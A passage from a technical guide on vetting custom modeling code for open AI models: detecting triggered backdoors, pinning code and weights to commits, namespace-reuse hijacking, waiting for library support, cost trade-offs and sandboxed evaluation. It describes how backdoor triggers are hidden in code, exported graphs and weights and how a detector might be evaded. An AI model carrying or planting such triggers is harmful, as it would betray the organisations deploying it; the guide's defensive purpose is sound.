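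Another defense monitors the model while it runs. Briglia and colleagues measured how similar each layer's representation was to the next layer's, and trained a detector on normal inputs to flag unusual sequences of these similarity scores. It caught all 500 triggered inputs for Qwen3-VL, with false alarms on 2.6% of normal ones. For BLIP, it caught 92.4%, with false alarms on 9.93%. It could usually identify the trigger word too, which would help a team find the code that responds to it.

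At a false alarm rate of 2.6%, a service with 10,000 requests a day would get about 260 false alarms, too many for people to investigate individually. The detector also can't help before release, because it has nothing to detect until someone uses the trigger. Briglia and colleagues expect an attacker could evade it by spreading the change over several layers.

For a very important model, the strongest option is to rewrite the forward pass from the published description and load the author's weights into it. A trigger in the author's code then won't be in the new version unless the programmer copies it without understanding it. The two versions should give matching outputs on ordinary inputs. Rewriting the code takes a lot of work, but it's essentially what happens when a library adds its own support for an architecture.

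The review should also cover the form of the model that the organization will run. In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) put a trigger into the exported graphs of two language models, where someone reading the Python files would not see it. A team that needs an exported graph should create it from the reviewed code instead of downloading the model author's.

### What the code cannot show about the weights

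Even a perfect review of the modeling code does not check the weights. An attacker who controls the training data can make a model misbehave when its input contains a trigger. Code review cannot detect this because the behavior comes from the weights, and the code itself contains nothing malicious.

A backdoor can also be split between code and weights. Briglia and colleagues stored their steering vector among the weights, where it looked like an ordinary bias (a number that a layer adds to its result). If a team loads such a checkpoint into a clean implementation, the list of unexpected weights should include the vector. This is a good reason to investigate every entry on that list, even if the model seems to work without it.

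The code also doesn't show whether the weights are the ones the author tested, what data they were trained on, or how well they perform. To assess these, the organization needs evidence about the publisher and its own tests of the model's behavior, as it would for a model without custom code. These tests can still miss a trigger that nobody thinks to try. An approval should therefore state that it covers only the code at a particular commit, so that nobody later mistakes it for approval of the whole model.

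### Estimating the hours

A rough estimate of the time needed is

$$H = \frac{L}{r} + T$$

where $L$ is the number of lines that need close reading, $r$ is the number of lines a reviewer reads per hour and $T$ is the time for testing. The comparison with the library supplies $L$.

The reading rate is the weakest part of the estimate. If the four files in the study by Briglia and colleagues averaged 1,000 lines, participants had to read 12,000 lines an hour to cover everything in 20 minutes, and the study suggests that this is too fast. For code dense with mathematics, 150 lines an hour is a more cautious assumption. A team can replace it with its own rate by timing the first 100 lines.

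Take a model like DeepSeek-R1, whose configuration file has 199 lines, or roughly 200. Assume that its modeling file has 1,800 lines, of which 700 differ from the nearest library file, and that testing takes six hours. The reviewer then has 900 lines to read closely:

$$H = \frac{900}{150} + 6 = 12 \text{ hours}$$

The next table varies these assumptions.

| Case | Lines to read | Lines per hour | Testing | Total |
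|---|---|---|---|---|
| With comparison | 900 | 150 | 6 hours | 12 hours |
| Faster reader | 900 | 300 | 6 hours | 9 hours |
| Slower reader | 900 | 75 | 6 hours | 18 hours |
| No comparison | 2,000 | 150 | 6 hours | about 19 hours |

In this example, the comparison saves about seven hours, which is more than reading twice as fast would save. A second independent reader would add another six hours to the first case, which seems worthwhile for a model that will handle confidential data. The estimate excludes outside packages, so it can be misleadingly low when a short modeling file relies on another library for most of its work, as the small ResNet example does with timm.

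Later versions should take much less time to review. hironakamura_ai recommends keeping the list of relevant files with their identifiers and, at each update, reviewing only what has changed. At 150 lines an hour, an update that changes 60 lines takes 24 minutes to read, plus the time to rerun the tests. This works only if the team has kept the exact version it reviewed.

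## Pinning the code together with the weights

A review covers only the files the reviewer read. Suppose a reviewer approves a model's code on Monday and the author uploads a new modeling file on Tuesday. A server that starts on Wednesday will run code that nobody in the organization has seen. The launch command hasn't changed, but it contains only the model's name, so the library fetches the latest version from the repository's default branch, main.

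This is easy to miss because servers start at different times. A service that adds machines when traffic rises can have some machines running Monday's code and others running Tuesday's. Even if the author only fixed a bug, the machines can give different answers to the same question.

Pinning to an exact commit prevents this. It matters most for models that run with the remote-code flag on, whether under an exception or from a reviewed fork.

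### What the revision argument fixes

If a repository contains both the weights and the Python code, the revision argument of from_pretrained fixes both. The value should be a full 40-character commit identifier. The argument also accepts branches and tags, but an author can move these to a different commit. Setting revision="main" therefore fixes nothing, and it hides the warning about newly downloaded Python files, which Hugging Face's code shows only if the caller gave no revision. An automatic check should look for the 40-character identifier, not just the word "revision".

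Several things that affect the model's behavior need a pin of their own:

| Part | What fixes it |
|---|---|
| Weights, settings and code in the same repository | revision |
| Code in a second repository | code_revision |
| Tokenizer | revision, in the call that loads the tokenizer |
| Files that the author's code downloads itself | An edit to that code |
| Transformers and other Python packages | Exact versions in the installation |

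Organizations often pin the model but miss the tokenizer, which a separate call usually loads. If the tokenizer has custom code and that call isn't pinned, it will run the latest version of the code.

Another gap affects teams that train an architecture from scratch. They often load only the settings and pass them to from_config, which builds a model with random weights. In Hugging Face's source code from July 2026, this function does not carry over the commit the settings came from, so a team can pin the settings correctly and still get the newest modeling code. Passing code_revision to from_config prevents this.

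An adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on top of a base model, can also redirect loading. If the named repository contains only an adapter, the library reads the base model's name from the adapter's settings and loads the base model's repository instead. The team then needs a commit for each repository.

### When the code is in a second repository

People who publish a fine-tuned or compressed version of a model often upload only new weights and leave the code in the original repository. In this invented example, smallco has compressed a model by novalab, and the settings file contains:

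```json
"auto_map": {
  "AutoConfig": "novalab/nova-7b--configuration_nova.NovaConfig",
  "AutoModelForCausalLM": "novalab/nova-7b--modeling_nova.NovaForCausalLM"
}
```

The part before the two hyphens is the repository that holds the code. If a user loads smallco/nova-7b-4bit with a revision, the library takes the settings and weights from that commit of smallco's repository, but it takes the Python files from the latest version of novalab's. The revision therefore doesn't pin the files that can run code. According to Hugging Face's documentation, code_revision exists for this case and defaults to "main".

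The full call needs both commits:

```python
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    "smallco/nova-7b-4bit",
    revision="4c7d1e90ab35f2686d0e9b7741c3fa58d2e6b019",
    code_revision="b80f26d35a9e4177c1d40e6b92fa738c05de61f4",
    trust_remote_code=True,
)
```

Floating code is a practical problem here even if everyone is honest. When novalab changes its modeling file, it presumably tests the change with its own weights, not smallco's compressed ones. If novalab renames a layer, for instance, smallco's stored weights may no longer match the code.

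Even after a team downloads the weights to a shared drive, the auto_map entry still points to novalab's repository on the hub. To fix this, the team can put the reviewed Python files in the same folder as the weights and delete everything up to and including the two hyphens from each entry. One internal version then covers both the code and the weights. This also works when auto_map takes classes from two repositories, which a single call cannot pin because it accepts only one code_revision and a commit from one repository does not exist in the other.

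The documentation lists `code_revision` for the functions that load models, but only `revision` for those that load configurations, image processors and audio feature extractors. However, the source code does pass on `code_revision` when it loads a model's configuration. For the other functions, a team can test the argument on an isolated machine by setting it to a nonexistent commit. If loading still succeeds, the argument has no effect.

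A program can also check which code a running model uses, because the commit that names the code's cache folder becomes part of the Python module's name. In the example, `type(model).__module__` should contain novalab and the commit beginning with b80f26d3. The program can compare this commit with the approved one at startup and refuse to serve requests if they differ. The code has already run by then, so the check catches mistakes but does not stop an attack.

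### Pinning in serving engines

vLLM has three separate launch options: --revision for the model, --code-revision for its code and --tokenizer-revision for the tokenizer. If an option is missing, vLLM uses the default version. It is safest to set all three, even when they contain the same commit. For the example, the command is:

```
vllm serve smallco/nova-7b-4bit --trust-remote-code \
  --revision 4c7d1e90ab35f2686d0e9b7741c3fa58d2e6b019 \
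  --code-revision b80f26d35a9e4177c1d40e6b92fa738c05de61f4 \
  --tokenizer-revision 4c7d1e90ab35f2686d0e9b7741c3fa58d2e6b019
```

Managed platforms may support fewer options than the engine they run. Cloudera sells data and AI platforms, and its *Supported vLLM command line arguments* includes --trust-remote-code but neither --revision nor --tokenizer-revision. Unless such a platform fixes the version another way, its users can permit remote code but can't choose the model's version. To pin it, they would have to deploy from a stored copy that doesn't change. Users would also need such a copy with any engine that has a setting for the model's version but none for the code's.

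### The same name under a new owner

An unpinned name can also start to refer to someone else's model. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of the security company Palo Alto Networks describe how this happens on Hugging Face. When a user or organization deletes its account, anyone can register the old name and upload a model under the same path.

If the author deletes the account, the model disappears and programs that load it fail, so somebody will probably investigate. A transfer is more dangerous because users see no interruption. Suppose a company buys another, moves the acquired company's models to a new account and deletes the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old names, so everything keeps working. If an attacker then registers the old account name and uploads a model with the same name as one that was moved, the redirect stops and users receive the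 attacker's model.

Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud platforms that offered models from Hugging Face. On both, they found models whose authors' accounts no longer existed. For each platform, they registered one of the abandoned names, uploaded a model under it that opened a connection back to them, and deployed the model. Both times they gained access to the environment running it. On Vertex AI, this was a container with limited access to the rest of the cloud, and on Azure they obtained the permissions of the model's endpoint.

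The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names an attacker could register, sometimes as the default value of a setting. They reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks those models from being deployed. The underlying risk remained when the article appeared in September 2025.

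A pin stops this attack. Git computes a commit's identifier from the files and their history, so the attacker's new repository will not contain the pinned commit unless the attacker uploads the original files again. Without that commit, loading fails, which is inconvenient but safe. But pinning only the weights does not protect a model like smallco's. If novalab deleted its account, an attacker could register that name and supply the code without any change to smallco's repository.

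Saraf and Balassiano recommend searching an organization's code for such names, including in comments and default values. The search should also cover the repository names in auto_map entries. Any name that Hugging Face redirects to a different author should be checked before the redirect breaks, particularly if the old account no longer exists.

### How often people leave versions open

Unpinned downloads were the most common medium-severity issue that Siddiq and colleagues found with Bandit on three hubs. They found 3,803 on Hugging Face, 983 on OpenCSG and 466 on ModelScope.

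The researchers scanned the Python code in model repositories, not the commands people use to launch models. Their findings therefore concern downloads made by that code, such as when a model fetches a second model to process images. A user can pin the weights and the code correctly and still receive the latest version of the second model. To prevent this, the reviewer needs to specify a commit in each such call or store the file in house.

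Bandit flagged 7.7% of Hugging Face's custom-code repositories for any reason, so at most 7.7% contained an unpinned download that the tool recognized. Some of these download calls may never run. The study does not measure how often users pin the models they load, which would better indicate how exposed organizations are.

Some developers think that choosing a revision also grants permission to run the code. This mistake is harmless because loading stops with an error. Others think that turning on trust_remote_code fixes the version, so they may believe they have approved one set of files when they have approved every future version too. An exception form should have separate fields for the permission and the commits.

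### One record for everything

The pins belong in one record, so that nobody can change the weights without noticing that the code needs attention too. This one continues the invented example:

```
Model:            smallco/nova-7b-4bit
Weights commit:   4c7d1e90ab35f2686d0e9b7741c3fa58d2e6b019
Code repository:  novalab/nova-7b
Code commit:      b80f26d35a9e4177c1d40e6b92fa738c05de61f4
Tokenizer:        same commit as weights, no custom code
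File hashes:      SHA256SUMS (all files from both repositories)
Transformers:     5.22.2
Extra packages:   einops 0.8.1 (hashes in requirements.lock)
Other downloads:  none
Reviewer:         J. Ortiz, November 12, 2026
Test results:     reference/2026-11-12
Stored copy:      internal mirror, nova-7b-4bit
Next check:       December 12, 2026
```

The record needs both commits and hashes because a commit specifies which version the server should send, while a hash lets the organization check what arrived. A script should make this check before loading the files, to catch any that were altered on a mirror or in a cache folder. The list of hashes must be stored where people who can change the model files cannot edit it.

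The record includes the library version because a different release can break the modeling code. Siddiq and colleagues found frequent complaints about such mismatches in the discussions they read.

Extra packages are easy to overlook. When packages are missing, Hugging Face's loading code prints an installation command without version numbers, so a user who copies it gets the current versions. The command also uses the name from the import line, which is not always the package's real name. For example, code that imports PIL needs a package called Pillow. An attacker could register a package under such an import name, so somebody should look up each package's correct name and record its version and hash.

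### Updating a pinned model

Say novalab publishes a new commit that corrects its attention code. The owner of the record can update the model in six steps.

1. **Fetch the new commit into a separate folder.** The old version stays in service.
2. **List what changed.** The command `git diff --stat OLD NEW` shows the affected files, with the two commits in place of OLD and NEW. The owner does this for each repository in the record.
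3. **Review the differences.** The reviewer reads the changed lines and enough of the surrounding code to understand them. Changes to the settings files matter as well, because a one-line edit to auto_map can replace the entire modeling file with one from another repository.
4. **Check the packages.** A new import may require another package or a newer version of one already in use.
5. **Rerun the tests on an isolated machine.** If the author changed only comments, the outputs should match the saved ones exactly. A correction to the attention code should change them, and the owner has to decide whether the new results are better. The tests must use smallco's compressed weights, since those are what the organization runs.
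6. **Change the record and the launch settings together.** It's sensible to try the new version on one server first and to keep the old files, so that the team can switch back.

In this case only the code commit, hashes, reviewer, date and test results change. If smallco had published new weights instead, the code review would remain valid as long as the settings file still pointed to the same code. The team would need to test the model's behavior, though, because new weights can change it completely.

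### Where pinning falls short

If someone pins the current version of a model's code while an attacker controls the author's account, every server will keep running the attacker's code, even after the author removes it from the repository. Reviewers therefore have to check the code before anyone pins it, and they should also confirm that the commit is part of the main branch's history. Hugging Face stores outsiders' proposed changes in the same repository as the author's code, so a revision copied from a tutorial could refer to code the author never accepted.

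Pinning also delays fixes. An author may correct a security flaw or a wrong formula within a day, but a pinned model won't receive the correction until someone reviews the update and changes the pin. Copied code has the same problem, but pinning is easier to manage because the record already lists the repositories to watch. Checking their recent commits monthly seems reasonable for most models, and takes a few minutes if nothing has changed. The library needs separate updates because pinning a model doesn't fix flaws in Transformers or vLLM, though it does close the gap between checking and loading that affected Diffusers.

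Finally, a pin refers to files that someone else stores. If novalab deletes its repository or rewrites its history, the pinned commit may disappear. Servers that already have the files can keep running, but a new server will fail to start, perhaps when traffic is high. The team can avoid this by keeping an in-house copy of both repositories, and should check that the model loads from that copy with the hub blocked.

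## Waiting for the library to support the architecture

An organization that won't run a model author's Python, and has no time to copy and review it, can wait until Transformers has its own code for the architecture. The model then loads with the flag off, and the library's maintainers take over much of the upkeep. Some models are supported on the day their weights come out, while support for others has taken most of a year.

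### How an architecture gets into Transformers

A Hugging Face employee, the model's developer or an outside volunteer can write the implementation. Hugging Face's *Contribute to 🤗 Transformers* describes four ways to contribute.

| Route | How it starts | When support arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Day-0 | The developer contacts Hugging Face a few weeks before release | On release day, in a new library version |
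| Same-week | Many users want the model, even if its developer never got in touch | Usually within a week |
| Post-release | Demand is weaker, and often a volunteer takes on an open request | After the release, with no set date |
| Hub-first | The developer publishes the model with remote code | Perhaps later, if the model becomes popular |

On the day-0 route, the developer and Hugging Face work on a private copy of the library until the weights are ready. Hugging Face reviews early drafts and sometimes writes the implementation itself.

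The contributor must first work out how the architecture differs from recent ones in the library and explain this to the reviewers. The contributor then writes a "modular" file that reuses existing parts and defines what is new, and a tool expands it into a complete modeling file. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* (2025), this greatly reduces the number of lines people have to write and review. The modular file shows maintainers much the same thing an in-house reviewer sees when comparing an author's file with the existing file most like it.

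The new files must pass automatic checks of their structure, and the contributor has to supply documentation and tests. Text generators can use the library's shared tests for such models. Hugging Face asks contributors to prioritize integration tests, which load a real checkpoint and run the tokenizer and the model together. Once the maintainers accept the pull request, the code is in the library's development version, and most users get it with the next release.

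### Support in serving engines

Developers of serving engines such as vLLM and SGLang can write their own version of an architecture, tuned for speed. They can also let the engine run the Transformers version, which makes a model available in the engine as soon as Transformers supports it.

Inference engines sometimes support a model before Transformers does. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an experimental model from September 2025, introduced a "sparse" form of attention that relates each token to only some of the earlier ones. DeepSeek's model card listed day-one vLLM support and ready-made SGLang containers for several kinds of chip. Transformers had an implementation by version 5.12.0 in mid-2026, perhaps earlier. A company that only wanted to serve the model with vLLM had no reason to wait for Transformers.

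Raschka argues in *A Technical Tour of the DeepSeek Models from V3 to V3.2* that DeepSeek published the experimental model to get engines and other tools ready for the final V3.2. V3.2 followed on December 1, 2025, with exactly the same architecture, according to DeepSeek (2026). A preview like this gives everyone time to prepare, including teams the developer has never contacted.

Remote code can still run when an engine supports the architecture. An engine can have its own model class and still load the author's tokenizer code from the repository, and two of vLLM's model files used to turn on `trust_remote_code` even if the user had left it off. A quick way to check is to launch the model on a patched version with the flag off.

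The library can also support an architecture only partly. For each token, V3.2 selects the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens, which is one in 64 at the maximum length of 128K tokens. According to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the library's version makes this selection but does not yet support the routine that uses it to reduce computation. The model works, but long texts take more computation than they should.

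### How long the wait has been

The table covers seven prominent models from 2025 and 2026, chosen to mix quick and slow cases. Several shipped with remote code. The sample is therefore not representative, and an average would mean little.

| Model | Developer | Weights published | Support in Transformers | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 20, 2025 | Code added March 28, 2025 | At least 67 |
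| Qwen3-Next | Alibaba | September 11, 2025 | 4.57.0, October 3, 2025 | 22 |
| Kimi Linear | Moonshot AI | October 30, 2025 | 5.17.0, September 10, 2026 | 315 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | January 27, 2026 | Code added July 3, 2026 | At least 157 |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | February 11, 2026 | 5.2.0, February 16, 2026 | 5 |
| Muse Glimmer | Meta | August 10, 2026 | 5.15.0, August 10, 2026 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2026 | None by 5.22.0, October 29, 2026 | Still waiting |

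The versions come from the library's release notes, including Hugging Face's *Releases* for Qwen3-Next, *New Model additions* for GLM-5, and Releasebot's copies for the later models. Featherless AI's *Kimi Linear 48B A3B Instruct* (2025) gives the date of Kimi Linear's weights. For R1 and K2.5, the table uses the day the code was added to the library, which may be earlier than the first stable release that includes it.

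R1 and the three Kimi models shipped remote code, and of the seven models, these four waited longest for built-in support. One explanation is that a developer who arranges support in advance doesn't need to publish Python files, so remote code is partly a sign that nobody arranged it. Remote code may also prolong the wait, because people who can already run a model have less reason to ask for built-in support. Seven models are too few to tell which explanation matters more.

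The 22-day wait for Qwen3-Next had a different cause. The maintainers had accepted the model's code before the weights came out, but had not yet included it in a stable release. A team in a hurry could have installed the development version, preferably pinned to one commit, and loaded the model on the first day with the flag off.

Support for K2.5 was still not quite complete after 157 days. Hugging Face's *KimiK-2.5, KimiK-2.6, KimiK-2.7* (2026) warns that Moonshot's repositories lack the correct fast tokenizer and refers users to a converted one in the contributor's personal account. An organization that follows this advice has a second repository to check and pin.

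Support for some older models has taken even longer. GTE is a 2024 Alibaba architecture for turning texts into vectors that a search engine can compare. It entered the library on September 30, 2026, more than two years after its publication. The new code also supports a model from the data company Snowflake that uses the same architecture, so one contribution can remove the need for remote code for models from several publishers.

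### Release frequency and the review queue

Weekly releases were meant to shorten the last part of the wait, between the library's developers adding support for a model and users getting it in a release. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers v5 release notes*, this took weeks for some models under the old five-week schedule.

In practice, the gaps between the nine minor releases from July 15 to October 29, 2026 ranged from 3 to 26 days. If a new model is equally likely to be ready on any day, its average wait for a release is

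$$W = \frac{\sum d_i^2}{2\sum d_i}$$

where $d_i$ are the gaps in days. Long gaps count for more because more models become ready during them. The gaps were 26, 16, 15, 20, 6, 9, 11 and 3 days, so

$$W = \frac{1804}{2 \times 106} \approx 8.5 \text{ days}$$

The old schedule would give an average wait of 17.5 days, and a strictly weekly one would give 3.5. The change saves about nine days on average, which would have been useful for Qwen3-Next but makes little difference to a model that waits 315 days for someone to finish the code. For important launches, Hugging Face doesn't always wait for the next minor release. It added GLM-5.3-Flash in a patch on the same day as version 5.16.0, and Reflection AI's Beam in a patch one day after 5.20.0.

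Reviewing new code is harder to speed up. In 2026 the maintainers announced that pull requests and comments written by AI agents were overwhelming the project, and that they were "currently bottlenecked by our ability to review and respond to them". They asked first-time contributors not to use coding agents for now. They will probably close without review any pull requests that look agent-written, and may block people who keep sending them.

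Hugging Face argues that someone who only forwards an agent's output adds nothing, because the maintainers could run the agent themselves. Other contributors may use AI if they disclose it, check every changed line and run the tests. They should also discuss the change with the maintainers before opening a pull request.

The maintainers use automation too. According to Releasebot's notes, a bot called sergereview made dozens of test fixes. In December 2025, Hugging Face described plans for a tool that would find the existing architecture closest to a new model and automatically open a draft pull request. Such a tool could make the code much quicker to write, but people would still have to review it.

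Nobody seems to have measured how much the large volume of agent-written code delays new models. Hugging Face still adds them, including at least seven in version 5.20.0 on October 15. Its usual rate over the previous five years was one to three a week. Requests with more activity move up the queue, so popular models are probably delayed least. An organization that wants a less popular model can at least comment on the open request.

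### What the library's review adds

More people read code in Transformers than a file in one author's repository. The maintainers review it before release, and many other projects build on it afterwards. Its tests also run again as the library changes, which rarely happens with an author's file after the model's launch.

When someone finds a mistake in the library, one release fixes it for everybody. For example, version 5.15.0 fixed a flaw that could make the library hang on a maliciously named tokenizer file. Serious flaws in the library usually get a public advisory, which a dependency scanner can match to the installed version. The scanner can't do this for copied code.

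The contributor guide's requirements for new models concern correctness, consistency and ease of maintenance, so the review is not a security audit. The LightGlue flaw, for example, was in one of the library's own models. Version 5.16.0 added ESMFold2, a protein-folding model, on August 26, 2026, and a patch the same day pinned the version of a kernel the model used "for security reasons". The library's tests could also miss a hidden trigger.

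The review also misses some ordinary mistakes. Version 5.18.0 corrected UMT5, a multilingual Google model whose decoder could use later text when computing earlier positions. Version 5.16.0 repaired Emu3's image generation, which an earlier change to the library had broken. More than five weeks after K2.5 entered the library, the August 10 release added integration tests for Kimi and corrected code that had swapped the height and width of images.

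Tests can also break without anyone noticing for a while. The integration test for the ModernVBERT model could not download its checkpoint from April until someone repaired the test in August. Very large models are harder to test because few machines can hold them. The tests for MiniMax M3, for example, now run only on machines with enough memory.

These fixes also count in favor of the library, because people found the mistakes and every user got the correction. For an important model, a team should still compare the library's version with the author's once, on an isolated machine, using the same test as for a vendored copy. This would probably have revealed the swapped height and width in K2.5, unless all the test images were square.

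### What an upgrade can break

To use a newly supported model, an organization usually has to upgrade Transformers, which can change how its other models behave. For instance, earlier versions loaded weights in 32-bit precision by default, but version 5.0.0 loads them in the format the author saved them in, often a 16-bit one. The same program can therefore give slightly different answers after the upgrade, without any error message.

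Other changes are more disruptive. Reorganizing the code that tracks positions in images made Pixtral, one of Mistral's image models, crash and produce wrong output when it used a fast attention routine. Version 5.20.0 fixed this but broke model loading on some older versions of PyTorch. A patch fixed the loading problem the next day.

Tools that depend on Transformers may not allow the upgrade. For example, the training framework VeOmni now supports only version 5.9.0, according to its notes. That version dates from May 20, 2026, according to Hugging Face's *transformers 5.9.0* (2026), and is too old for both K2.5 and Kimi Linear.

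The simplest solution is to run the new model in its own container with the newer library and keep the other models on the older version until someone has tested them on the new one. Until then, the organization has to maintain two installations and apply security fixes to both. If it has saved reference outputs for its existing models, it can rerun those models on the new version and move each one once its results match.

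### When support does not come

Siddiq and colleagues found developers asking the maintainers of official libraries to take over the custom code for particular models, so that nobody would need the flag. Developers in regulated fields or with models in production worried whether models that depend on the flag would keep working over the years. Others complained that the library changed without enough warning or instructions for adapting their code.

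The researchers say the flag falls short of what these developers expect. The developers' requests are reasonable, but Hugging Face doesn't promise to adopt every architecture, and a model that few people use may never get built-in support.

Continuing to run the author's code in the meantime is also unreliable. The loading instructions on Moonshot AI's page for Kimi K3 turn the flag on, but a developer building a small test for llama.cpp reported in *Modeling code*, a post about a copy of the model, that the released Python fails on ordinary processors and on Transformers 5.15 or later. The post includes a workaround, but a team that applies it then has to maintain its own version of the code.

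It therefore makes sense to set a decision date when the wait begins, perhaps 30 days ahead. On that date, somebody should check whether the architecture has an open pull request, whether the maintainers are reviewing it and whether the model's developer is taking part. If the work is progressing, the team can set a new date. If nobody has started, the team should look for another model with a supported architecture, or for a serving engine that already has its own implementation of the current one.

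If neither exists, the team can vendor the code as a stopgap or contribute the implementation itself. A team that has already rewritten the forward pass for its own review has done much of the work, but it still has to fit the code to the library's conventions and answer reviewers' questions, possibly for months. Once a release includes the architecture, the team can delete its private copy.

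## Weighing review work against delay

An organization that wants a model its library doesn't support can vendor the author's code now or wait for built-in support. Vendoring takes staff time, while waiting means losing the model's benefits in the meantime. A rough calculation can show which loss is smaller, although most of its inputs are guesses.

### The break-even delay

The table defines the symbols and gives the values for an invented company, with all amounts in euros.

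| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $H$ | Hours needed to review, package and test the copy | 30 |
| $c$ | Cost of one hour of that work | 120 |
| $u$ | Upkeep of the copy per week | 120 |
| $v$ | What the model is worth per week, beyond the best supported alternative | 1,000 |
| $t$ | Weeks until a library release supports the architecture | Unknown |
| $q$ | Probability that the author's code is malicious | 0.1% |
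| $m$ | Probability that the review misses malicious code | 20% |
| $w$ | Probability that the library's own version of the architecture is malicious | 0.004% |
| $D$ | Damage if malicious code runs in production | 500,000 |

Vendoring costs the initial work, the upkeep until the library takes over, and the remaining risk that the review missed something:

$$C_{\text{vendor}} = Hc + ut + qmD$$

Waiting costs the lost value and the much smaller risk that someone slipped malicious code past the library's maintainers:

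$$C_{\text{wait}} = vt + wD$$

The comparison leaves out backdoors in the weights and flaws elsewhere in Transformers. Both choices use the same weights and the same library, so these problems would do about the same harm either way.

Setting the two costs equal and collecting the terms with $t$ gives $(v-u)t = Hc + (qm-w)D$. The break-even delay is therefore

$$t^* = \frac{Hc + (qm-w)D}{v-u}$$

Vendoring is better than waiting if support takes longer than $t^*$ weeks. It is never better if the model is worth no more per week than the copy's upkeep. The organization also loses the model's value while it prepares the copy, so if preparation takes one week, the break-even delay is one week longer than $t^*$.

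It's easy to overstate $v$, which is only the value the new model adds over the current one. If a chatbot earns €10,000 a week with its current model and would earn €10,500 with the new one, $v$ is €500 a week. That extra value may also disappear before the library supports the architecture, if somebody releases an equally good model that the library can already load. In that case, $t$ should run only until that release.

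### A worked example

The 30 hours consist of 12 for the review estimated earlier, 6 for a second reader and 12 for packaging the copy. At €120 an hour, this comes to €3,600. Upkeep takes an hour a week. The difference in risk is 0.02% minus 0.004% of €500,000, or €80, so

$$t^* = \frac{3600 + 80}{1000 - 120} \approx 4.2 \text{ weeks}$$

For a three-week wait, about as long as for Qwen3-Next, vendoring would cost €4,060 and waiting €3,020. For a ten-week wait, roughly as long as for DeepSeek-R1, vendoring would cost €4,900 and waiting €10,020.

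The company has to choose without knowing how long the wait will be. A reasonable rule is to wait 4.2 weeks and then vendor the code if support still hasn't arrived. If support arrives sooner, waiting was cheaper than vendoring. If it arrives later, the company has lost €3,680 compared with vendoring on the first day, however long support takes. (Computer scientists call this the ski rental problem, after a skier who must choose between renting and buying skis without knowing how many days the season will last.) The rule is for cases where the timing is uncertain. If nobody has started an implementation, the company may as well vendor the code immediately.

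### Which assumption decides the result

The next table shows how the break-even delay, in weeks, varies with how much the model is worth and how likely its code is to be malicious. The other inputs are the same as in the example.

| Value per week | 0.01% malicious | 0.1% malicious | 1% malicious | 10% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €200 | 45 | 46 | 57 | 170 |
| €1,000 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 15 |
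| €5,000 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.8 |

The break-even delay depends far more on the value per week than on the probability. Raising the weekly value from €200 to €5,000 cuts the delay from almost a year to less than a week. Raising the probability a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1%, lengthens the delay by only about a quarter.

Published rates of malicious or suspicious models differ by a factor of about 100. *Models Are Codes* (2024) describes a scan of 705,991 models on a mirror of Hugging Face at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, which found 91 malicious ones, about 1 in 7,800. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) ran 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face in spring 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, about 1 in 2,600. They scanned another 224,164 by August 19 and found 105, or 1 in 2,100. According to The Next Web (2026), the security company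 Protect AI examined more than four million models and flagged 51,700, about 1.3%, for unsafe or suspicious issues.

The last figure is probably much too high as an estimate of malicious models. When Ali and Case ran four scanners on 10,000 models, the tools together flagged 565, but a manual check confirmed only 8 as malicious. If the same share of Protect AI's flagged models were malicious, the rate would be about 1 in 5,500, close to the rates in the two other studies. This correction is rough because the tools differ.

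None of these studies measured malicious modeling code. The 41 models hid their code in pickle and similar weight formats, and Ant Group's scan covered weight files and dataset scripts. A model that a company wants to use also differs from a randomly chosen upload. The probability of malicious code should be lower for an established developer's official repository and higher for a copy from an unknown account. The 0.1% in the example is a cautious guess.

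If the possible damage is large enough, it can matter more than the value per week. In the example, the difference in risk exceeds the cost of the initial work once the damage $D$ is above €22.5 million. With damage of €50 million, the break-even delay rises from 4.2 to 13 weeks.

By the same numbers, the review itself may not be worth its cost. With two readers and the testing, it takes 18 of the 30 hours and costs €2,160, but it reduces the expected damage by only €400, from €500 to €100. As protection against malicious code alone, it pays for itself only if the damage would exceed €2.7 million or the probability of malice is above 0.54%. A company may still want the review because it also finds honest mistakes, and because a firm that could not survive the loss should not rely on an average. But reducing the possible damage may be cheaper than reading more lines of code.

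### Running unreviewed code in isolation

Isolation is a third option between vendoring and waiting. The organization runs the author's unreviewed code on a machine where it can do little harm, to find out whether the model is any good. It requires a review only if it wants to use the model in production.

The University of Oxford's *Use Open-Source AI models safely* recommends that staff first test any open model with test data and sandbox credentials, give it no write access to shared systems, and destroy the environment afterwards where appropriate. Providing no credentials is even safer, since a local test rarely needs any.

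The procedure has five steps:

1. A download machine fetches the exact commits of the weights and code, and records their hashes. It does not import any of the files.
2. On a separate build machine without credentials, someone installs the required packages in a container image. (Installing a package can run code too.)
3. The evaluation machine receives the image, model and test questions as files. Its network connection is then turned off.
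4. The test program loads the model with the remote-code flag on, runs it and writes the answers to one output folder.
5. After the container has stopped, another machine collects the answers. It accepts only plain text below a fixed size, because hostile code could put anything in that folder, including a pickle file. The evaluation machine is then erased.

With Docker, a common program for running containers, the command for step 4 could look like this:

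```
docker run --rm --gpus 1 --network none --read-only --tmpfs /tmp \
  --user 1000:1000 --cap-drop ALL --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  -e HF_HOME=/tmp/hf -e HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1 \
  -v /staging/model:/model:ro -v /staging/tests:/tests:ro \
  -v /staging/results:/out \
  eval-image python /tests/run.py /model /out
```

The model and the tests are read-only, and the code can write only to the output folder and a temporary folder. The code needs the temporary folder because Transformers copies an author's Python files into its cache before importing them.

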